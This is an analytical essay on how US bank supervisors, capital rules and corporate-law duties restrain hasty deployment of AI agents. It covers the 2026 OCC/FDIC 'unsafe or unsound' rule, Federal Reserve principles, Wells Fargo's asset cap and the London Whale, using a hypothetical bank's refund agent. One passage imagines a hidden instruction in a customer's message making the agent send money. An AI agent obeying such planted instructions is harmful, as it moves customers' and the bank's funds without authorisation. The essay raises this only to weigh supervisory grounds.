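| Matter requiring attention | A violation of banking law, or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or threatens the deposit insurance fund | Correct the problem, with the board's knowledge |
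| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, or other grounds such as a violation of law | Stop the practice and make the repairs in the order |
| Fine | For example, a reckless unsafe practice that forms a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings a gain | Pay up to $25,000 a day before inflation adjustments, or more if the bank knowingly caused a substantial loss |
| Limit on growth | A term that regulators can write into an order | Stay under the ceiling until it has made the repairs |

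Supervisors can raise a problem privately by issuing a "matter requiring attention." The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes a confidential written report to managers and the board that sets out what is wrong and what the bank's practices should look like once it is fixed. Supervisors can also lower the bank's confidential rating. Analysts pressing for a launch therefore don't learn from either step that an examiner has objected to it. Shareholders usually find out only when supervisors issue a final order, which is normally public.

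A bank that ignores a formal finding doesn't automatically face an order. In their new rule (Federal Register, 2026), the OCC and the FDIC state that failing to fix a matter requiring attention isn't in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To issue an order, they have to show that the underlying problem meets the higher standard for one.

### What counts as unsafe since November 2026

When the Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced the model risk guidance in April 2026, they wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But in a footnote they kept the power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. How far that exception reaches depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which Congress never defined.

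Some courts had relied on a description that John Horne, a federal regulator of savings banks, gave Congress in 1966. He called a practice unsafe if it departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage. The OCC and the FDIC have kept the part about prudence, but their rule requires that the practice has already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, is likely to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to the law firm Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*, no regulation had previously defined an unsafe or unsound practice.

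The agencies asked whether they should define "likely" as a percentage, such as 10% or 51%, and decided against it. Harm has to be more than speculative or merely possible, but it doesn't have to be more likely than not. Financial harm means losses or other damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) adds that damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count if it is unrelated to the bank's financial condition.

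The standard for a matter requiring attention is lower. Examiners need only show that material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, which can include conditions that aren't the most likely. The agencies give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They say that throughout 2022, examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding to a bank vulnerable to one.

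A violation of banking law can also justify a finding, but the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations, meaning those that form a pattern, have more than a minimal effect on the bank or its customers, call for more than minimal compensation, or involve insider misconduct. For lesser violations, they can do little more than require the bank to fix the breach. Failing to meet the agencies' own safety and soundness guidelines does not count as a violation.

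### An untested agent that has lost nothing

Suppose Calder's refund agent has run for six weeks without a loss and with no daily limit on payouts, and the bank earns $600 million a year.

The examiner first has to show that launching without an independent test was imprudent. This can be hard because the agencies declined to list generally accepted standards, even though some commenters asked for clarity about novel activities. They also agreed that a bank needn't follow what they consider best practice. The model risk guidance excludes agents, and the OCC's examiner framework is optional. If most banks are launching agents in the same hurried way, the head of cards can argue that Calder is doing what is generally accepted. The agencies partly anticipated this argument and reserved the right to find a widespread practice imprudent.

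Harm is the bigger obstacle. The agent can pay out at most $1 million a day. If it normally pays about $60,000 a day, somebody should notice a fraud within a day or two, so the fraud might cost $2 million, or 0.3% of a year's profit. That is hard to call material. The rule does tell examiners to use a lower threshold and look more closely at individual business lines when a bank is riskier or more complex. But the agencies don't expect to count harm to a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank as a whole.

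The agent's mistakes could also hurt customers instead of the bank. If it wrongly refuses 40 disputes a day worth $30 each, customers lose $1,200 a day and Calder's earnings rise. Commenters asked the agencies to count consumer harm, and the agencies replied that this was beyond their authority unless the harm also raised safety concerns or broke the law. Wrongly refusing card disputes may well break the law. But the OCC and the FDIC don't issue findings for violations of federal consumer financial law to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so they could issue one to a bank with $8 billion and the same agent, but not to Calder. At banks of Calder's size, these violations are mainly the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

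So the examiner would probably have to settle for an observation, which wouldn't require Calder to correct anything, tell its board or submit a plan. Examiners aren't allowed to track whether the bank acts on the observation, or to turn it into a formal finding just because the bank has ignored it for several years. They can use the underlying facts to support a lower rating, and they can issue a finding later if the bank or its circumstances change enough to meet the standard, for example if Calder gives the agent much wider permissions.

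Suppose Calder lets the agent send transfers of up to $50,000, still with no daily limit, and it handles 2,000 of them a day. Calder could now lose $100 million in a day, a sixth of the year's profit. If the examiner can also show that a hidden instruction in a customer's message makes the agent send money, a formal finding looks justified even before any customer has tried this. The agencies accept similar reasoning for cyber security. Their example is a bank that runs outdated operating systems or neglects security updates, weaknesses that its other controls may not make up for.

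An examiner has to take into account any other control that makes up for a weakness. If Calder limited the agent to $10,000 a day, the examiner would have no grounds for a finding even if nobody had tested the agent. This seems right, since the limit protects the bank better than a validation report would, though it doesn't protect customers whose refunds the agent refuses.

Cases in the middle are harder. The retailer in the earlier example faced a 10% chance of a $200 million failure, which $8 million of controls would have removed. A $200 million loss would be a third of Calder's annual profit, so the harm would clearly be material. But few people would call a 10% chance "likely", so an order would be difficult. A formal finding might be possible if the examiner could show where the 10% came from. An examiner may therefore be unable to insist on controls even when they are worth more than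 twice what they cost.

The rule covers only banks, and the agencies still judge the people who run them by the older standards. The agencies had planned to include individuals but dropped the idea because one person's misconduct rarely does material harm to a large bank, so someone could have misbehaved there without consequences and then done the same at a smaller bank. In principle, Calder's head of cards could face action for recklessly launching an untested agent even when the bank itself could not.

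### Are weak procedures an early warning?

Some opponents of the rule argued that a bank's policies and procedures weaken before its finances do, so supervisors who step in only once material harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. The agencies replied that these commenters hadn't demonstrated the link and that the claim didn't match the agencies' own supervisory experience. They added that examiners can still make observations about weak procedures, and can go further where a weak procedure meets the rule's standard.

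The agencies are right that a missing document often doesn't indicate a larger problem. But they didn't publish the experience they cited, so outsiders can't check it. Their position also fits AI agents poorly, because before an agent's first serious failure, the absence of testing, limits and a named owner may be the only evidence an examiner could have. Waiting for financial signs makes more sense with loans, where missed payments appear months before the losses do.

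Other commenters feared that the rule would encourage banks to improve their financial performance at the expense of controls. This fear is close to the worry about capital market pressure. The agencies answered that they expect banks to operate prudently and to deal properly with any material financial risk. That is a hope, because bank managers can't always be relied on to do this, which is why banks need examiners.

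The agencies' argument about time is stronger. One supporter of the rule complained that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff spent more and more time complying with examiners' demands. The agencies acknowledged that they had often kept findings open long after a bank had fixed the problem. If two of Calder's ten validators spend the year proving that the bank has fixed old problems, they aren't testing the refund agent. Examiners' time is limited as well, and an examiner who writes up a badly formatted model inventory may have no time left to examine an agent that can move $100 million a day.

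The OCC expects the reduction in findings to save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year, or about $100,000 each. It did not estimate the cost of finding problems late. It accepted that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, which in extreme cases could lead to a bank's failure, but thought this unlikely because examiners would concentrate on the most important risks. It may soon be clearer how many findings will remain. According to Cooley, the FDIC has reviewed all its open findings against the new standard and will tell each bank which ones it is keeping, closing or downgrading.

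Sanneh (2026) writes in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. In February 2026, before the rule was final, a group of Democratic senators asked the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw the proposal, partly because examiners would have to wait until harm was likely instead of possible (Orrick, 2026). In their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, they wrote that Congress hadn't created these powers to let banks take "whatever risks they want until something goes seriously wrong".

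Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, returned to the subject on 23 October 2026 in two letters, one to the Federal Reserve and one to the OCC and the FDIC. *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* (Bracken, 2026) reports that she asked all three agencies to rescind their new policies. She was concerned about cyberattacks, which AI is making more frequent and capable. She argued that examiners may be unable to quantify whether such a risk is abnormal, and that leaving weaknesses unfixed would lead to more frequent and severe attacks. The Federal Reserve confirmed receiving its letter but didn't comment further.

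Warren wrote that examiners can act on a weakness only if harm is likely, but that is the test for an enforcement order. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention on a lower standard. Although Warren's letters dealt with attacks on banks, not agents that banks launch themselves, her point about numbers applies at least as well to those agents, because a new agent has no history of losses on which to base an estimate.

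### The Federal Reserve's own standard

The Federal Reserve isn't part of the joint rule. It supervises bank holding companies, such as the one that would own Calder, and some state-chartered banks, and it has set out its standard in instructions to its staff. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), dated 30 April, tells staff not to assume that past practices will continue. The statement still lists spotting significant threats to a bank as early as possible among the main aims of supervision.

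Under the April wording, quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell, staff may issue a formal finding on safety grounds only if a problem has already caused significant harm to the bank's finances, or if it would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank didn't fix it in time. They must reach this view in good faith, using the available tools to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. But the OCC and the FDIC declined to require numerical estimates because a figure built on subjective assumptions would give a false sense of precision.

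The Federal Reserve issued its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* on 24 September 2026. Bracken reports that staff must now believe a bank's practices create "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to its financial condition before they take enforcement action over unsafe or unsound practices. Horne also used the word "abnormal" in 1966, but he required only that abnormal loss be possible.

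Calder's untested refund agent would probably get only an observation from the Federal Reserve too. An examiner who wanted to go further would have to estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened, in a system that may change next month. The examiner might also worry about being reported, because the Federal Reserve encourages banks to report any of its staff who don't follow the principles, according to Starling, a risk-management firm. That is a reasonable check on overreach, but it discourages examiners from writing borderline findings.

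These are instructions to staff, so a new head of supervision could change them fairly quickly. The OCC and the FDIC would need another rulemaking. Anand and colleagues found that the three agencies are asking banks more questions about AI, but for now the agencies are also limiting what examiners can do about unsatisfactory answers.

### The Wells Fargo cap

Wells Fargo is the clearest case of a regulator tying a bank's growth to the repair of its controls, though the case did not involve AI. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million.

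On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and risk management. The bank had to submit plans, carry them out and have outsiders review the results. On the next trading day its shares fell about 9%, while the wider market fell about 4%. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025. While the cap was in place, JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

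In Stein's terms, the cap made spending on controls visible to investors. Once growth depended on the repairs, analysts had a reason to ask about them every quarter, and a chief executive who cared only about the share price had a reason to finish them. A fine doesn't create these incentives. The $185 million fine was less than 1% of the roughly $22 billion that Wells Fargo earned in 2017, and investors could forget about it once the bank had paid.

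But the cap came 16 months after the fines and years after the misconduct began, so it punished a failure instead of preventing one. An asset cap also does little to slow the use of AI, because a bank that can't grow can still raise its profit by cutting costs, for example by replacing staff with agents. For Calder, a limit on the agent itself would fit better, such as a maximum of $10,000 a day in refunds until validators have finished their tests. The law lets regulators use an order to restrict particular activities as well as growth.

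Supervisors would still need grounds for the order. Wells Fargo was very profitable throughout the scandal, and most of the direct harm fell on customers. Under the Federal Reserve's current wording, it would be difficult to show that the bank's sales practices created an abnormal probability of abnormal harm to its finances. The bank's violations of law would still be grounds, so a similar cap might be possible. The Federal Reserve would have much weaker grounds for an order over an untested AI agent that had broken no law.

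### Does the capital charge make a bank careful?

Banks must also hold capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, against operational risk. This requirement applies even if no examiner has criticised the bank. If hasty AI launches raised the requirement, investors would have to pay for the risk before any losses occurred.

The Basel Committee's formula starts with the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size based mostly on its income over three years. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, which might be about Calder's size, the result is €270 million (€120 million plus €150 million).

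The bank then multiplies this by a figure that depends on its past losses:

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

Here B is the €270 million, and L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If the losses average €18 million, L is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the charge stays at €270 million. If an AI agent then causes a single loss of €100 million, the ten-year average rises to €28 million and L to €420 million. The multiplier becomes 1.145 and the charge about €309 million.

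| Extra loss in one year | Average yearly losses | Loss multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €18 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €20 million | €20 million | 1.03 | €279 million |
| €100 million | €28 million | 1.14 | €309 million |
| €500 million | €68 million | 1.53 | €413 million |

The €100 million failure raises the bank's capital requirement by €39 million. If capital costs 10% a year, the extra requirement costs the bank €3.9 million a year until the loss drops out of the ten-year average, or €39 million in total. A manager who was willing to risk losing €100 million to support today's share price is unlikely to change course over another €39 million spread across a decade.

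The charge also rises only after a loss, so a bank with 40 untested agents and a clean record pays the same as it would with none. Staff costs don't enter the business indicator, so a bank that dismisses its testers saves their salaries without raising its capital charge. Small, scattered mistakes, like Calder's $30 refunds, are mostly left out too, because the Basel standard excludes losses below €20,000 unless several come from the same event.

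In many places even the €39 million doesn't apply. The Basel Committee lets national regulators set the multiplier at 1 for every bank, and both the EU and the UK have done so. The bank in the example would then hold €270 million whether its agents had lost nothing or €500 million. One argument for this is that past losses are a poor guide to future ones, and a bank might have sold the business that caused them. Another is that a multiplier based on losses may tempt managers to argue that a failure wasn't an operational loss. Supervisors can still demand extra capital from a single bank with weak controls. This could work before anything has gone wrong, but supervisors would again be criticising controls that haven't yet failed.

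In July 2023 the US agencies proposed a version of the formula for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, in which losses could raise the multiplier above 1 but it could never fall below 1. They didn't adopt it, and in March 2026 they published a new capital proposal. An AI failure will raise a US bank's charge under the new formula only if the final rule includes a multiplier that can rise. Calder may not be affected either way, because under the rules in place before the proposal, only the largest and most international US banks had a separate capital charge for operational risk, and a bank with $60 billion in assets normally did not.

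## Have bank rules slowed risky deployment in practice?

Bankers may behave more carefully because examiners keep asking questions, even if the examiners rarely take formal action. This effect is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are very large or already in trouble, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that supervision makes banks riskier.

### Banks that get more attention

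Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the geography of the Federal Reserve. The Fed has twelve districts, whose boundaries date from its founding, and the Reserve Bank in each one supervises the bank holding companies based there. At the end of 2014, the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore be among the most important in the St. Louis district, but not in New York.

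Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in a district, roughly the five largest, received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts, neither of them near the top of its own district, and compared them from 1991 to 2014.

| Measure | Top banks, compared with their matches |
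|---|---|
| Share of loans going bad | About half a percentage point lower, or a quarter lower |
| Chance of a bad-loan rate among the worst 5% | Less than half |
| Swings in earnings | About 40% smaller |
| Capital ratios | No significant difference |
| Growth in assets and loans | No significant difference |
| Profitability | Similar |

The difference in the average share of bad loans is only marginally significant. The evidence for smaller swings in earnings is stronger, and top banks did especially well in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9–10% smaller swings in earnings, which protects a bank from failure about as well as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

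Both groups faced broadly the same regulations, so Hirtle and colleagues attribute the difference to the time examiners spent, not the text of any rule. They suggest that supervision may give risk managers more influence inside a bank and balance its interest in short-term profit. Calder's validators would need that influence when the head of lending wants to launch early. But the study can't show how supervision had its effect, or rule out that the leading bank in a small district is careful for other reasons, such as having a valuable local business to lose.

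Studies that use other methods mostly agree. Hirtle and colleagues cite one that linked more frequent mandatory examinations to lower loan losses and higher profits, and others that found banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. They also cite older research that found slower lending under tougher supervisors.

The study is weaker evidence about AI. It ends in 2014 and leaves out the very largest banks, which had no comparable bank in another district. Top banks had fewer bad business loans, and probably fewer bad property loans, but the study found no such difference for consumer loans. Banks have long relied most on automated scoring in consumer lending, so the results are no evidence that extra attention improved the decisions most like those of Calder's credit model.

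There seems to be no comparable study of model validation. The 2011 guidance reached most large banks at the same time, which left few similar banks to compare them with, and validation reports are confidential. The 2026 guidance may make such a study possible because it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Researchers could compare losses from faulty models at banks just above and just below that line. They would learn little about AI agents, which the guidance excludes regardless of bank size.

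The closest evidence concerns the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks understated the risk of their trading more when they were short of capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that German banks, especially those with the most to gain, systematically underreported the risk of their loans after regulators let them use their own models. Banks in both studies were subject to rules and review, but they still understated their risk.

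### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, ran the trades from London. The positions were so large that other traders called the trader responsible the London Whale. The bank published its own inquiry in January 2013, and a Senate subcommittee published another that March.

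The office had to keep its value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, below $95 million. JPMorgan used the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate one. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit, while the office asked the bank's model reviewers to approve a new way of calculating value at risk.

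The reviewers approved the new model on 30 January. For the same positions on 27 January, the old model estimated the risk at $132 million and the new one at $66 million, so the office was back under its limit without selling anything. By the end of March the traders had roughly tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

To measure how much a rate had moved, the new model should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it mistakenly divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the change is 0.2 points. Dividing by the average, 2.1, gives a move of 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 4.2, gives 4.8%. Every movement therefore looked half as large as it was, and the portfolio looked safer. Because the model ran on spreadsheets and staff had to copy data between them by hand, Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats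 the mistake as an example of a very common problem.

JPMorgan had a model review group separate from the traders, and the 2011 guidance was nine months old when the group approved the model. The reviewers noticed that the spreadsheets were prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the trading office would automate the process, and it never did. They did little testing of their own, and the person who built the model had never built one of this kind. The bank's inquiry found that the office had pressed the reviewers to hurry because it was over its risk limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

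The reviewers could have caught the problem without finding the formula. When a model halves the estimated risk of an unchanged portfolio, the drop needs an explanation, and they could have compared both models' estimates with the portfolio's actual daily losses over the previous year.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides for investors from that July, described the Chief Investment Office's judgment, execution and escalation as poor. The bank admitted that scrutiny hadn't kept up with the growing complexity of the office's portfolio. Some of the office's risk managers hadn't felt independent enough to challenge the traders, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. The OCC's examiners failed to ask for data that the bank had stopped sending, and learned of the trades from newspapers on 6 April.

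The faulty model removed one of the clearest warnings, but a correct model might not have prevented the loss. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate inquiry, and managers mostly let it carry on. They had already raised one limit in January and could have raised another.

The office rushed the new model to get under its limit without selling, and as far as the inquiries show, investors didn't cause the rush either. On 13 April the bank told investors that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, and on the earnings call Dimon dismissed the newspaper stories as "a complete tempest in a teapot." On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. Its shares fell about 9% the next day, and the board later halved Dimon's pay for the year. Shareholders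 can punish bad control severely, but here they did so only after the bank had disclosed the loss.

Regulators then ordered the bank to improve its controls. According to Business Insider, the model review group grew significantly after the loss and the sanctions, and the bank later cut more than 20 people from it. The cuts may have been sensible, since rapid growth can create duplicate jobs, but they are also consistent with the bank spending on validation mainly while regulators are watching.

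The London Whale case shows that validation can fail under pressure, but not how often it does. Banks have no reason to announce that their validators blocked a bad model, and a prevented loss doesn't lead to a Senate investigation.

### Are banks slower to adopt AI?

Insurers and international banks are among the most closely supervised firms in the UK, and they are more likely to use AI than financial firms overall. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks were using AI, compared with 75% of all respondents.

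Financial firms seemed more cautious about what they let AI do. They rated 62% of their AI uses as having low importance to the business and only 16% as high, and just 2% of uses made decisions with no human involvement. But the survey covered only financial firms, so it can't show that retailers were bolder. Firms were also reporting to their regulators, so they may have overstated their caution. When asked which regulations held them back, they most often named data protection and privacy laws, which retailers also have to follow.

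In the company scores by Yu and colleagues, 93% of the banks in the S&P 500 had reached at least the pilot stage in 2025, compared with 65% of retailers. But only 8% of banks had AI in production, compared with 12% of retailers. Among companies that had started, that is about one bank in twelve and nearly one retailer in five. This is what we would expect if supervision let banks experiment but slowed their launches. However, the production figures rest on one bank and about two retailers, so the gap would almost disappear if one more bank had moved into production.

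Official US statistics cover many more firms but are no better for this purpose. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. In early 2024 the rate was 18% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 1.4% in construction. Neither sector has a prudential supervisor, so most of the variation between sectors must come from something else, such as how much of the work happens on a computer. A figure for finance and insurance wouldn't isolate the effect of bank rules either, because most firms in that sector are small insurance agencies, brokers and advisers, and each counts as much as a large bank.

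Credit unions offer a closer comparison with small banks, since both take deposits and lend to households. A May 2025 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on AI in finance found that the National Credit Union Administration's guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail. The agency also had no power to examine the outside technology companies that credit unions rely on. If credit unions deployed AI more recklessly than small banks, that might suggest that detailed guidance helps. But credit unions belong to their members and have no share price, so they face weaker capital market pressure than listed banks as well as weaker rules. If the two kinds of lender behaved alike, these differences could be cancelling each other out. The GAO didn't measure which kind of lender deploys AI faster.

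Even a large and reliable gap in AI deployment between banks and retailers could come from banks' old computer systems and long-established risk departments rather than the rules. A simple count of AI systems also can't show whether supervision delays agents that make payments more than tools that transcribe meetings.

### The cost of waiting

Bankers complain that validation delays useful tools, including some that would make banks safer. Suppose Calder's old fraud model misses $300,000 of fraud a week, and a new one would miss only $200,000. If validation takes 20 weeks, waiting costs $2 million. If the new model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $5 million before anybody noticed, validation saves at most $500,000 on average, so the bank would do better to launch at once.

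This is a good argument for treating such tools differently, and regulators accepted part of it in December 2018, when the federal banking agencies and the Treasury's financial crimes unit encouraged banks to try new methods of catching money launderers. They said a pilot shouldn't by itself expose a bank to criticism, even if it failed. Presumably they thought fear of examiners was keeping banks from adopting better tools.

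But instead of launching the new model alone or waiting, Calder could run both models and stop any payment that either one flags. If the new model overlooks a kind of fraud that the old one catches, the bank loses nothing extra. The new model might still block honest customers, but staff would quickly notice the complaints and could cap the number of payments it stops each day. A bank can't protect itself this way with an agent that sends money, because the old system doesn't check the agent's payments before they go out.

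If a full validation takes 40 working days, the model spends eight of the 20 weeks being tested and the other 12 waiting for a free validator. Hiring enough people to halve the queue would save six weeks, worth $600,000 on this model alone. Much of a rule's apparent cost can therefore come from having too few testers. Banks seldom publish how long validation takes, let alone how much of that time is queueing, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules or understaffing more often cause the delay. Hirtle and colleagues found that banks with more supervision didn't grow more slowly or earn less, which is some reassurance, but their data don't show how quickly those banks adopted new software.

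The best evidence in the industry's favour comes from mortgages. Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and Vickery (2019) found that US lenders with fully online applications, mostly non-banks, processed mortgages about 20% faster than other lenders after adjusting for the kind of loan and borrower. Their borrowers didn't default more, so faster lending need not be careless. However, most US mortgages end up with government-backed programmes that set their own standards, so a lender's own model can do less damage than Calder's could in personal loans. The study also covered years in which few borrowers defaulted, when a weak model is harder to spot.

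### Activity that leaves the banks

Strict rules for banks may push risky activity into firms that don't face them. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) studied the US mortgage market, where the share of loans made by non-bank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks retreated most where regulation burdened them most, and non-banks partly filled the gap. In their model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the non-banks' growth and technology for about 30%. Those rules concerned capital, mortgages and lawsuits much more than model validation, which probably costs a bank far less than extra capital.

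A rule can reduce failures overall even if some risky activity moves to lenders it doesn't cover. Suppose banks would launch 100 risky agents, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, for an average of ten failures. A rule cuts the chance to 4%, but 20 of the agents move to unsupervised lenders, where the chance is 15%. The average is now 3.2 failures at the banks and three elsewhere, or 6.2 in total. With these invented figures, more than half of the agents would have to move before the rule increased the total number of failures. But failures at unsupervised lenders might hurt customers more, because nobody may be checking whether those lenders can afford to remedy the harm.

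Upstart, a listed company whose AI model assesses borrowers for other lenders, shows how a firm can leave a review that slows it down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had promised in a "no-action letter" not to act against Upstart under fair-lending law over its use of the model. In return, Upstart let the Bureau review significant changes to the model. In April 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables, and the Bureau said it needed time to study them. Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change the model without waiting, and the Bureau ended it that June.

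Upstart's shares had lost more than half their value on a single day in May, after it lowered its revenue forecast. The timing suggests that market pressure may have played a part, but Upstart had asked for the changes before then, and a company that depends on one model has good commercial reasons to keep improving it. The case is also fairly mild, because Upstart gave up only its protection and remained subject to fair-lending law.

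Banks that lend through a company like Upstart are still responsible for their own loans, so bank supervisors can oversee some of this lending. But many of Upstart's partners are small banks and credit unions, which the 2026 guidance mostly doesn't cover.

### Supervisors who want banks to go faster

In December 2025 the OCC described investing too little in new technology as a risk to banks. This is reasonable up to a point. A bank that runs payments on a program few people still understand may suffer a long outage, and one that can't detect new kinds of fraud will lose money to them. If supervisors criticised only new systems, they would encourage banks to keep old ones that work badly.

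But it does change the balance of power inside a bank. Calder's validators could once assume that the examiner would, if anything, side with them against the head of lending. Now the head of lending can quote the examiner's own agency on the danger of falling behind. If banks come to believe that examiners mark them down for slowness, supervision will add to the pressure from investors instead of offsetting it. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened.

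Regulators can encourage firms to use AI without weakening testing. In October 2025 the FCA opened its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can experiment with AI using computing power and software from Nvidia. This makes it cheaper to test a system before it reaches customers, which should help small firms most.

The effect of the OCC's warning will depend on which investments its examiners push for. Replacing Calder's old payment system is slow and expensive, and earnings pressure tends to delay such projects, so a push from an examiner would help. If examiners instead ask why the refund agent isn't live yet, they would only be repeating a question that analysts already ask.

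## What restrains firms that have no prudential supervisor?

No examiner will ask the hypothetical retailer why its refund agent went live untested, but its managers answer to a board, an outside auditor and the courts, and in Europe they are also subject to a law on AI. Most of these checks take effect only after something has gone wrong, when the managers have already benefited from launching early.

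### The board's duty to monitor

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law sets their directors' duties wherever they do business. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors never set one up or deliberately ignored the one they had. The law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that both kinds of claim require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

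The best-known oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. According to the Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023), about 44% of such claims succeeded in the 14 months after the ruling, but only about 8% after that. Success here mostly means that a judge refused to dismiss the claim at the start. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) studied all of Delaware's oversight cases and concluded that the duty of oversight has changed what boards do, but that courts rarely hold directors liable.

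Shareholder claims against directors do better when the company had specific regulations to follow. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, let shareholders sue the directors of Clovis, a drug developer whose clinical trial had to follow strict protocols and federal rules. The hotel company Marriott is closer to an ordinary firm using AI. After hackers stole guests' data, the same court agreed that cybersecurity deserves the board's attention, but it dismissed the claim in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson*. The shareholders hadn't shown that the directors had ignored known violations or knowingly left security failures unrepaired.

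The retailer's directors therefore face little risk of liability. No US regulation sets out how to test a refund agent, so a court would probably treat an early launch as a business risk, which directors are free to take. Weak rules on AI also weaken the board's duty. Directors of a food company that relied on AI to detect contamination might face more risk, since Matera argues that AI can become critical in the legal sense when a firm depends on it for safety or compliance. But Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI as of 14 May 2026.

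A court can find that a board did its job even though a serious accident followed. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued, pointing to dozens of warnings in three years of reports to the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. The court held that the reports showed directors doing their job, and noted that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

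This should reassure a company that hesitates to list its untested AI systems for fear that the list will be used in a lawsuit. But it also gives directors less reason to make sure the reports they receive are any good. Matera warns that a fall in the number of alerts can mean that a monitoring system is failing. Suppose the retailer's fraud alarm flags 200 refunds a week in March and 40 in June, though the agent is paying as many as before. Directors who are told about the drop and do nothing may be acting in bad faith, while those who aren't told are safer because they can't deliberately ignore a warning they never received.

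Before a launch, directors' duty of oversight restrains a firm only through the advice that lawyers give its board, because lawsuits come much later. Shareholders settled an oversight case at Meta in 2025, after it became the first of its kind to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*. In March 2026, after more than a decade of litigation, the Blue Bell case became the first to complete a trial, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win. A chief executive worried about the next earnings call is unlikely to be influenced much by the prospect of a trial in the late 2030s.

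### Audits of financial controls

An outside auditor comes every year, whether or not there has been an accident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed US companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an auditor must test those controls too. The company must disclose any serious gap in the controls, called a material weakness, so investors can see a problem they would otherwise miss.

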